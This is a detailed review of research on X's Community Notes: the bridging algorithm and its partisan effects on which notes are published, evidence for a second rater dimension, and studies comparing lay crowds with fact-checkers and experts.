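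Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this with the note factors, which are available even when the post is gone. They treated a positive factor as a sign that the author was on the left and a negative one as a sign that the author was on the right.

| Posts that had disappeared | Probably left-leaning authors | Probably right-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a published note | 45.2% | 35.9% |
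| Posts with only unpublished notes | 19.3% | 16.9% |

Among American posts that had at least one proposed note and had not been deleted, 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors had a published note, compared with 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors. Correcting for the deletion rates in the table raises these figures to about 12% and 16%. Deletion explains some of the gap, but a right-leaning author's post is still about a third more likely to have a published note.

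Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the politically engaged users in their sample may delete more than these averages suggest. If the right-leaning rates in the table are correct, though, left-leaning authors would need to have deleted about 60% of their posts with published notes for deletion to explain the whole gap. That is possible, but well above the 45% estimate.

The factor is also an imperfect guide to which side a deleted post's author is on. Published notes tend to have factors close to zero, where a few ratings can change the sign. Misclassified posts would make the two parties' deletion rates look more alike than they are. The same problem weakens another of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's findings, that notes with positive and negative factors are published at statistically indistinguishable rates. That finding would contradict Renault and colleagues only if the sign reliably identified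 the author's side.

The archive therefore shows that raters split by party, and that a surplus of Democratic contributors alone is unlikely to explain the 2.3 ratio. The ratio could still reflect a higher rate of misleading posts, selective deletion, or a difference in how readily each side accepts corrections, and the archive can't fully separate these explanations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest saving posts as soon as they receive a note, before their authors have a reason to delete them. This would settle the effect of deletion, but separating the other two explanations would also require independent checks of the posts' accuracy.

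### Elections and other contested subjects

In practice, party splits most clearly affect which subjects get published notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes in the same country, from one month before each vote to one week after.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
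| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The rate for election notes was less than half the overall rate in the United States and about three quarters of the overall rate in the other three countries. The "all notes" column includes election notes, so the gap between election notes and all other notes is wider than the table shows. The researchers identified election notes by keywords, some as broad as "president" or "economy". They repeated the calculation with random halves of each keyword list to see how much the choice of words affected the results.

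Up to March 2025, X published 6.0% of American notes on domestic politics, 11.7% of those on the war between Russia and Ukraine, and 39.0% of those on scams. The share varied even more between individual accounts. Among surviving posts with a proposed note, X had published a note on 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign, 2.6% of those from Elon Musk, and 33.1% of those from one prominent conspiracy account.

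Part of this difference may arise because most notes are about politics, so the model's axis reflects raters' political positions and not, say, which football team they support. Two fans of the same team can agree on a one-sided note about a match, and if one votes left and the other right, the model counts their agreement as bridging. Some notes on sport or entertainment may therefore pass without support from raters on both sides of the subject.

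Citing sources can help a note win support from both sides. American notes that cited professional fact-checkers were published 21.3% of the time. The rate was 26.9% when the contributor had a right-leaning rater factor and 17.6% when they had a left-leaning one. This may be because raters on the left already trust fact-checkers, so a right-leaning contributor who cites one starts with some support from both sides. But contributors choose when to cite a fact-check, and they may do so mostly for claims that are easy to disprove.

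### Does bridging leave too much uncorrected?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Community Notes under-moderates polarising content "by design". They are right about the mechanism, since a note that splits raters by viewpoint gets a low intercept even if it is accurate. It is harder to show that too few notes are published as a result, because we can't determine how many of the withheld notes deserved to appear by comparing topics.

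The closest thing to a direct test is a small review by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that the institute's analysts read the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections that had received the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of the 25, so its algorithm had withheld at least nine of those 11. Some of the posts left without a note falsely claimed that the 2020 election was stolen.

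In the same review, the algorithm withheld at least 12 of the 14 notes that the analysts did not endorse, which supports the other side of the argument. A lower threshold would probably have let through some notes the analysts endorsed and some they did not. The sample is too small to estimate the proportion, and the most-voted notes are probably among the most contested.

Defenders of bridging can reply that it is meant to withhold contested notes. As Chuai and colleagues explain, majority rule would let a politically one-sided group of raters push its own notes through, and earlier research found that politically balanced groups judge more accurately. De la Fuente and colleagues add that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes, and that this trust could fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. An experiment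 could do so by showing people notes selected with a lower threshold.

The reply gives a good reason for withholding many contested notes, but withholding accurate ones still does harm. How much harm depends on what else corrects the false claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that X originally meant its programme to complement professional fact-checking. Meta has replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes, so a false claim that divides raters there may not be corrected by notes or by fact-checkers.

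Researchers can't yet measure how often this happens at Meta. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 midterms, about a quarter of which were about American politics. Meta doesn't release the notes it withholds, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of political notes it published.

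## Is there disagreement that left and right do not explain?

Two people can vote for the same party and still differ over whether to believe a health agency, a newspaper or an official statistic. X's model gives each rater a single viewpoint factor, so it can't record politics and trust separately. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the single factor misses anything by refitting the model with two factors for each rater and each note. This adds one term to the formula for a predicted rating, the second rater factor times the second note factor. Each rater and note then has a position on a plane instead of a line.

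Rotating the map does not change any predictions, so the researchers had to choose a first axis, and chose the direction along which notes differ most. They interpreted this axis as left versus right because notes on immigration and elections divide raters strongly along it, while notes on scams and cryptocurrency mostly fall near the middle.

### Why the size of the second axis proves nothing

In the June 2026 data, the first axis accounts for 57.4% of the variation in notes' positions and the second for 42.6%. The second axis's large share is not strong evidence of a real division, because a model fitted to noise also gives its second axis a large share. Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, so that everyone still rated the same notes but the values were unrelated to who gave them. Two axes fitted to the shuffled ratings split the variation 50/50, since noise favours no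 direction and the model uses its axes about equally. A fit to the July file with three axes gave shares of 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%, which would mean three divisions of similar importance if shares were a reliable measure.

For the same reason, the 200 dimensions that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* fitted are not a count of real divisions. The study dropped the penalties because its purpose was to describe raters in detail, not to predict new ratings.

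Prediction is a better test, because a model that has only memorised quirks in its data will do no better on ratings it hasn't seen. Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured its error on the hidden ones. With the shuffled ratings, two axes predicted slightly worse than none. With the real ratings in the July file, the error fell:

| Axes | Error | Error squared | Reduction in squared error |
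|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 0.1422 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0952 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0840 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0836 | 41% |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with no axes already accounts for each rater's leniency and each note's general appeal, so its squared error of 0.1422 measures the disagreement they don't explain. Adding one axis reduces this by a third, and adding two reduces it by 41% (1 − (0.2899 / 0.3771)²). Much of the disagreement is therefore systematic, meaning that the model can predict it from how a person rated other notes and how other people rated the same note.

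The remaining 59% includes more than carelessness. Some of it may reflect what a rater knows about the subject, which the model has no data on. Even a perfect model would make errors, because the question is nearly yes-or-no. If a rater has a 70% chance of choosing Helpful and otherwise chooses Not Helpful, the best prediction is 0.7, and its average squared error is still 0.21.

The second axis also improved prediction in each of five other random splits of the data, by 0.015 to 0.030. On the June ratings, the error was 0.3759 with no axes, 0.2936 with one and 0.2784 with two. Compared with no axes, one axis reduced the squared error by 39% and two reduced it by 45%. The predictable share may be higher in the June file because it has more ratings per rater. The third axis lowered the error by only 0.0008, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether it reflects a weak real division or overfitting.

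### Do raters' positions carry over to new subjects?

An axis that predicts ratings may not represent a viewpoint, since it might only sort notes by subject or separate contested notes from uncontested ones. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos left out notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of the COVID ratings to estimate the COVID notes' positions, and predicted the other half. They did the same for Ukraine.

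| Subject | Error with no axes | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

Adding the second axis raises the reduction in squared error from 24% to 50% for COVID and from 16% to 46% for Ukraine, so on both subjects it contributes more than the first. When the researchers shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the gain disappeared. Contentiousness can't explain the gain, because the model has to predict which raters will like a note, not just that people will disagree about it.

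The subjects weren't completely separated, though. The researchers assigned each note to the first topic whose keywords it matched. "President" was a keyword for elections, which came first, so a note about Ukraine that mentioned a president counted as an election note and stayed in the data used to position the raters. This may have made the Ukraine result look somewhat stronger than it is, but it is less of a problem for COVID.

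### Which notes divide people along the second axis?

| Topic | Average distance from centre, first axis | Average position, second axis | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |

Notes about Ukraine are only slightly more partisan than notes about scams, yet X publishes them less than half as often. Immigration and election notes divide raters almost entirely along the first axis, which is left-right. To be published, COVID notes need support from raters who disagree along both that axis and a second one.

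Andreou and Sirivianos's 27.2% for scams is lower than the 39.0% for American notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reported in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, the preprint of their 13-country study. The 27.2% figure covers all countries, and Andreou and Sirivianos's keywords for scams include words as broad as "fake". Their keywords are mostly English and matched only 21% of all notes.

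The second-axis column can also hide divisions, because notes on opposite sides cancel out when their positions are averaged. Notes about Israel and Gaza average only −0.091 on the second axis, but they spread about as widely along it as along the first.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes that unite left and right but divide people along the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, they took the 20% that were least divisive on the first axis and sorted them into five groups by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the centre and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

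The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes far out on the second axis attract fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes notes with few ratings. Without a minimum, the published share falls 17-fold for notes farther out on that axis, from 45.8% to 2.7%, instead of sixfold. Disagreement between left and right is still the bigger obstacle to publication. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5% of those that united left and right but split raters along the second axis, compared with only 0.45% of those that split left and right but united raters along that axis.

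### Would a second axis get these notes published?

Adding a second axis to the model would not change the outcome for a note that divides raters by trust in institutions rather than politics, because X's current rule publishes notes by their intercept. Suppose the global mean is 0.5 and, on both the left and the right, half the raters trust institutions and rate the note 0.9, while the other half distrust them and rate it 0.1. The note then averages 0.5 on each side. Ignoring regularization penalties, a one-axis model gives it an intercept of zero and no political slant, just as if every rater were lukewarm. A two-axis model captures the split over trust but attributes the approval to raters' viewpoints, so the intercept is still zero.

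Adding a second axis can make publication harder. If four fifths of the raters on each side are trusting, the average rises to 0.74 and the one-axis intercept rises to 0.24, but the two-axis intercept stays at zero.

The real data show a similar pattern. With one axis, the average intercept falls from 0.793 in the least divided of the five groups to 0.581 in the most divided. With two axes, it falls from 0.801 to 0.563. These averages include notes with any number of ratings. Nobody checked the notes' accuracy, so some of those with lower intercepts may also be less helpful.

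A second axis would matter only if X also changed its rule for publishing notes. Andreou and Sirivianos note that requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Under the more permissive rule, X could publish a note that both trusting and distrusting people on the right like, even if the left rejects it. The researchers don't choose between the two rules.

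A new rule would also need a definition of neutral, because a note's intercept reflects the approval expected from a rater whose factor is zero, and ratings alone don't determine where zero is. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* Every predicted rating stays the same if one subtracts a number from every rater's factor and adds that number times each note's factor to the note's intercept. In their example, one note has an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of −1, and another has an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of +1. Moving the neutral point by 1 changes the intercepts to −0.2 and 1.6, which reverses the ranking.

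With one axis, the penalties set the neutral point by pulling it part of the way towards the average rater. Gamba and colleagues show that every added axis has the same ambiguity about where neutral lies. If the second axis measures trust in institutions, a two-axis rule would have to treat some level of trust as neutral.

### Is the second axis really trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos present the label as their own interpretation. They infer it mainly from the order of the topics, since COVID and Ukraine, where people argue over official and scientific sources, are furthest out. The idea is plausible, as *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which compares political attitudes in 155 countries, also treats anti-elite sentiment as a dimension with no left or right end. It also fits Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that X's single axis partly follows attitudes to elites.

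The other evidence for the label is weaker. Contributors tend to write notes that match their own position, with a correlation of 0.538 on the first axis and 0.358 on the second. Andreou and Sirivianos treat the second correlation as evidence for the label, but one would expect such a correlation for any lasting viewpoint. It may also arise partly because people write and rate notes on the same subjects.

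The COVID and Ukraine test supports the claim that raters differ in a second, lasting way, but it doesn't show that this difference is trust either. The second axis in that test correlates equally weakly with both axes of the main fit, with an absolute correlation of 0.26 for each.

Other traits could account for part of the axis. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, leniency and the square of a rater's left–right position together explain 9.6% of the variation along it. The groups to which X assigns raters by region, country or language explain 7.1%, compared with 3.9% of the variation along the first axis. Even added together, these shares leave more than 80% unexplained, so none of these traits can replace trust as the main explanation. But the groups may be too coarse to capture every regional difference. Asking a sample of raters how much they trust particular institutions, and comparing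 their answers with their positions on the axis, would directly test whether it reflects trust.

Raters with at least 50 ratings form two groups along the first axis but spread continuously along the second. If the second axis is trust, most people fall somewhere between trusting and distrusting, and a rule that requires agreement between two sides would have to set a cutoff between them.

### Do small languages get fewer notes?

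Greek notes are one reason to take regional explanations seriously. They are less divisive than average on the first axis (0.279 against 0.388) but more divisive on the second (0.458 against 0.307). X also publishes few of them, which could mean that the algorithm works badly for small languages. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos calculated what each language's publication rate would be if its notes had the same mix of rating counts as notes overall.

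| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| French | 295,419 | 34 | 13.96% | 14.35% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

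The adjustment closes the Greek gap, so the main problem for Greek notes seems to be a shortage of raters. Only Hindi stays below the overall rate. But the adjusted figures may be too high for languages with few ratings, because publication can bring a note more ratings. The counts are also approximate, since the researchers detected languages by script and accents. Spanish had no category, and many Spanish notes were counted as Portuguese.

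Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in small languages rather than lowering the threshold for those languages. A small pool of raters is the easiest for a coordinated group to take over.

### The case for keeping one axis

When X chose to use one dimension, it said it expected to add more as the data grew. Elon Musk has described the system as if it already had several. In December 2023, a contributor proposed a note objecting that X's code supported only one (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Andreou and Sirivianos report that every scoring model in the system, including the separate models for topics and groups, still represents viewpoint with a single dimension.

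Goyal and colleagues give two reasons for using a single factor. A typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so extra factors may absorb noise and make the estimates of note quality less reliable. They also point to the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes and a second has been negligible since the early 2000s.

The comparison with Congress is weak. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension can fit legislators' votes well even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues. Raters don't have to vote with a party, and fewer than half of the notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data concern the United States.

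The argument from sparse data is stronger, although Goyal and colleagues' own results count against part of it. They used 45 million ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 US election. In their appendix, adding a second axis to the standard one-axis model lowers its squared error on hidden ratings from 0.082 to 0.071, or by 13%. Andreou and Sirivianos's figures imply a reduction of 12%. The two gains are similar even though the teams used different samples, one of them limited to notes on political posts. For comparison, the rater-quality measure that Goyal and colleagues propose lowers the one-axis model's error by 2.6%.

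But X needs to estimate the quality of notes, not to predict ratings, and here the second axis has a cost. Goyal and colleagues estimated each note's quality from a small random sample of its ratings and compared the result with the same model's later estimate:

| Ratings used | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.961 |
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.543 |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.275 |
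| 80 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.066 |

With 10 ratings, the error is 17% higher with two axes than with one. The difference almost disappears by 80 ratings, and at 160 the two-axis model has the lower error. The median note in the June 2026 data had 37 ratings, so a second axis would probably make the scores of many notes less stable. However, the comparison only measures how quickly each model's scores approach their own final values, and those values can be wrong. X could use one axis until a note has enough ratings and then add the second, but neither team tested this.

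## Where do lay raters and experts part ways?

X's archive doesn't identify experts, so it can't show whether a virologist and a layperson rate a vaccine note differently. To find out, researchers have asked experts and laypeople to judge the same items, usually news articles rather than notes.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay and expert ratings of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, plus the publisher's name for half the participants. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online. Both groups labelled their articles true, misleading, false or can't tell, and rated them on seven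 scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged into one score.

### How often do experts disagree?

The three fact-checkers chose the same category for only 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 on political ones.

Carelessness is an unlikely cause of the fact-checkers' disagreements. In a trial round of 20 articles, they had up to half an hour per article. When they differed substantially, the researchers discussed the article with them and found that the disagreements were reasoned. Other experts disagree about as much. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations. The correlation among four journalists who judged the same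 207 articles was 0.67.

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how closely any crowd's ratings can match theirs. Suppose each fact-checker's score is a shared expert view plus independent error. If two fact-checkers' scores correlate at 0.62, someone who knew the shared view exactly would correlate with either fact-checker at only √0.62, or 0.79. That person's correlation with the average of three fact-checkers would be 0.91, because the fact-checkers' errors partly cancel out.

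Crowds also do worse on the articles that divide experts, so some of what looks like lay error is uncertainty that experts share. Allen and colleagues used the crowd's average score to separate articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. With 26 raters who saw the publisher's name, the AUC was 0.86. It levelled off at 0.90 to 0.92 when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and at 0.74 to 0.78 when they disagreed.

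### Can a crowd match one fact-checker?

Allen and colleagues formed politically balanced crowds and compared each crowd's average score with the average of the three fact-checkers. For crowds of eight raters who saw the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. For crowds of 22, it was 0.66, significantly above 0.62. The researchers concluded that a small crowd can match professionals, at a cost of about $0.90 per article for ten raters.

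Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* that this comparison favours the crowd. The crowd had to predict the average of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker had to predict one other, whose score contains more error than an average. If the fact-checkers' scores are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. In the direct comparison in Allen and colleagues' appendix, the crowd does slightly worse than a fact-checker.

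Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable result on fresh news. Each day, they picked the most popular story from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and politically unclear. Fact-checkers from major news outlets and about 90 American adults judged each story within 72 hours of publication. The researchers counted a crowd as correct if its verdict matched the fact-checkers' most common answer.

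In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report that crowds of lay raters stayed below 63% when the researchers took the most common answer. A single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning methods for combining lay answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

Resnick and colleagues then used articles from both collections. They asked laypeople and four journalists to rate how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7, and tested how well each group's ratings predicted those of a journalist left out of the group. When laypeople only read the articles, eight of them did as well as one journalist, but even 54 did not match two journalists.

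| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues | Resnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 flagged by Facebook | 135 popular stories from low-quality sites | 368 from the other two collections |
| Time since publication | Weeks to years | Up to 72 hours | Weeks to months |
| What laypeople read | Headline and opening lines | Full article | Full article |
| Experts | 3 fact-checkers | 6 fact-checkers | 4 journalists |
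| Measure | Correlation with the experts' average | Match with the experts' most common verdict | Correlation with one journalist |
| Crowd against one expert | Slightly worse on equal terms | Worse | Better with eight or more raters |

Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the choice of articles explains much of the difference, because people judge mainstream news better than news from low-quality sites. Resnick and colleagues checked this by rerunning their analysis on 98 fringe articles from Godel and colleagues' collection. Laypeople agreed less with journalists on these articles, but journalists also agreed less with each other, so article choice alone doesn't explain why Godel and colleagues' crowds fell short.

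Timing is a more plausible explanation than reading the full article, since Resnick and colleagues' raters read full articles and performed well. In the first 72 hours, a layperson may find no correction to read, but months later the truth may be widely known. However, Resnick and colleagues also used a different question, a different benchmark and carefully screened raters, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

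Chance may also have contributed. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 stories, a score of about 65% has a margin of error of eight percentage points. The choice of experts adds more uncertainty, because one unusual journalist among three or four can lower the standard the crowd has to meet.

None of these crowds closely resembles X's volunteers, because the researchers recruited the raters and gave them articles to judge. David Rand, who worked on the study by Allen and colleagues, warned in an interview quoted by ZME Science that when people can rate whatever they like, those who want to game the system may dominate. Facebook, which had a stake in the results, paid for Resnick and colleagues' study and supplied the articles for Allen and colleagues, who could not audit how it had chosen them.

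### Do contributors' notes agree with experts?

Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, compared Birdwatch contributors with professionals on real posts. They started with 11,871 tweets that had notes and paid workers to match them to claims that fact-checkers had already judged, which produced 2,208 matches. They then compared the fact-checkers' verdict with the note writers' majority view of whether the tweet was misleading. Leaving out claims that the fact-checkers found uncertain or impossible to verify gives these counts:

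| Fact-checkers' verdict on the claim | Most writers called the tweet misleading | Most writers called it not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |

Excluding ties, contributors and fact-checkers agreed on 1,492 of 1,724 tweets, or 86.5%. Someone who called every tweet misleading would have matched the fact-checkers more often, on 89.2%. Contributors mostly write notes about posts they consider misleading, and most of the matched claims were false, so the two groups would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only about 0.06 for these counts.

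Kappa probably understates how much contributors agreed with fact-checkers, because some of the disagreements come from how tweets were matched to fact-checks. One tweet correctly stated that the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, was real, and a contributor confirmed it. The matched fact-check had rejected the claim that a survivor, David Hogg, was an actor. The two verdicts were compatible, but the comparison counts them as a disagreement. When fact-checkers found a claim credible and contributors called the tweet misleading, the most common reason was that the tweet contained several claims and the two groups had checked different ones.

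In most of the matched cases, the fact-check was also older than the tweet, so contributors could have looked up the answer. For 129 tweets, however, the note came before the fact-check, and contributors responded about ten times faster on average. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that one note in twenty refers explicitly to fact-checking sources, and that the share is higher on sensitive topics, so part of the crowd's accuracy depends on the work of professionals.

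Saeed and colleagues have less evidence about raters, but it points to a larger gap. For 656 notes, they compared raters' opinions of the cited sources with scores that journalists had given the same websites. In 238 cases (36%), the journalists' score was high but most raters did not credit the note with high-quality sources. One note cited PolitiFact and AP News to confirm that Joe Biden was president, and 12 of its 14 raters rejected the sources. Saeed and colleagues attribute such cases to partisanship. However, the form asked whether the note was helpful *because* it cited high-quality sources, so a rater who disliked the note for another reason might have answered no.

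Experts have also audited notes directly. A team led by the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). The notes cited highly credible sources in 49% of cases, moderately credible ones in 44% and low-credibility ones in 7%.

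The audit is good evidence that contributors wrote accurate notes on a technical subject, but it can't show whether raters distinguish accurate notes from inaccurate ones, because only one of the 205 notes (0.5%) was inaccurate. The sample also covers only COVID-19 vaccination. PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* reports that the team found 657 notes on that subject in a collection of 45,783.

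### Does searching for evidence help?

Fact-checkers look for outside evidence before they decide, but most laypeople in these studies did not. Resnick and colleagues tested whether this matters by randomly dividing their raters into three groups. The first group only read the article. The second also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. The third reviewed up to four of the second group's links, chosen to include the favourites of liberals, moderates and conservatives.

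| | Read only | Searched | Reviewed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one layperson with one journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |

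Searching individually and reviewing shared links both improved raters' agreement with journalists and agreement between liberals and conservatives. Shared links brought the two groups closest together, but large crowds did better when everyone searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who saw the same links also made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. On political articles from the Facebook collection, even 54 people who had searched did not match three journalists.

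The searchers may also have been more diligent to begin with. Of the people assigned to search, 28% passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. Some of the improvement may therefore come from who stayed in the study.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which searching online made people's judgements worse. In the first, the researchers randomly encouraged some people to search online before judging news published in the previous 48 hours. This made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

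In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Among those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false or misleading. Searching still raised belief in false articles by 6.6 points when new participants judged the same articles three to six months after publication.

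Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Low-quality sites often copy one another's stories and use distinctive phrases, so searching for one of those phrases turns up several pages that seem to confirm the claim. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded participants' search results. People whose results included lower-quality information were more likely to believe the false article.

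The two teams measured different things, which may partly reconcile their findings. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sites. If searching made people trust every article more by the same amount, they would believe more false stories, but their ratings' correlation with journalists' ratings wouldn't change. This can't be the full explanation, because that correlation rose in Resnick and colleagues' study. Their raters had also passed tests of political knowledge and of the instructions, and had to pick out the best evidence instead of just looking for some.

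Community Note raters are in a similar position to Resnick and colleagues' third group, since the note usually supplies a link. But one contributor chose that link, so raters don't get the same range of evidence. Language models may be able to choose better sources. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which language models wrote more accurate health notes than people did, and tended to select higher-quality sources when they gathered their own evidence.

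### Which experts should the crowd match?

"Expert opinion" can mean different things even when the science is settled. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), three climate scientists, three journalists, 49 journalism students and 26 freelance workers each rated the credibility, from 1 to 5, of the same 50 popular articles about climate and the environment.

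The average rating of 15 laypeople correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only 0.72 with the scientists'. Raising the number of laypeople to 25 did not improve their agreement with the scientists. The journalists' ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.77, so the crowd was almost as close to the scientists as the journalists were.

The experts' written comments suggest why. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, while scientists put more weight on evidence and accuracy. All three journalists gave a BBC News article 5 out of 5, while all three scientists gave it 3. One journalist said the BBC's name added to the article's credibility. One scientist objected to the word "hothouse" in the headline because it suggested runaway warming, which the scientist considered impossible on Earth.

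An outlet's reputation can also lower the ratings of an accurate article. The scientists rated the right-leaning Daily Wire's report on an academic study 1.67 points higher than the journalists did. One journalist marked it down because of other material the site had published.

Each expert group had only three people, so individual differences could explain part of the gap. The ratings of one scientist, with a background in social science and environmental studies, had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the other two, compared with 0.72 for each of the other scientists. The journalists didn't specialise in science, and science reporters might have rated more like the scientists.

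### Knowledge, criteria and effort

Resnick and colleagues describe a rating with a simple model:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise

A rating can differ from the truth because the group's average opinion of the article does (the group offset) or because the rater differs from that average (rater noise). Averaging more raters reduces the noise but not the offset. Among people who searched for evidence, the ratings of two random laypeople correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.65 for two journalists, so laypeople's ratings were noisier. The averages of two random groups of 18 laypeople correlated at 0.94. When one group was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was 0.88, which shows that the two sides also had different offsets.

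Lack of effort makes ratings noisier, and it can also bias the average rating if hurried people make the same mistakes. Allen and colleagues' raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each article, so some of their disagreement with the fact-checkers probably reflects how little they looked at. But Bhuiyan and colleagues recommended that raters spend up to 10 to 15 minutes per article, and their crowds still differed from the scientists. Aslett and colleagues found that extra work can also lead people to worse evidence.

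General knowledge mainly affects the noise in people's ratings. In Allen and colleagues' study, both Democrats and Republicans agreed more with fact-checkers if they had more political knowledge. Restricting a crowd of 26 to the more knowledgeable half did not significantly improve its performance, because the less knowledgeable raters' errors largely cancelled out. But it did roughly halve the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Godel and colleagues' crowds also gained little, reaching 64% when limited to people with high political knowledge.

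Specialist knowledge is harder to replace by adding raters, since a thousand people who don't know that runaway warming is impossible will all miss the problem with the BBC headline. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a concern from *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) that contributors with the right expertise may never see the posts that need it. Augenstein and colleagues conclude that community efforts are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers.

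Researchers can mistake a shared bias for knowledge. In Resnick and colleagues' study, among raters who had searched for evidence, it took about two liberals or between five and six conservatives to match one journalist. Liberals may have known more about these stories, or they may have shared a political bias with the journalists. The ratings fit both explanations, and the researchers say they can't tell which group was closer to the truth.

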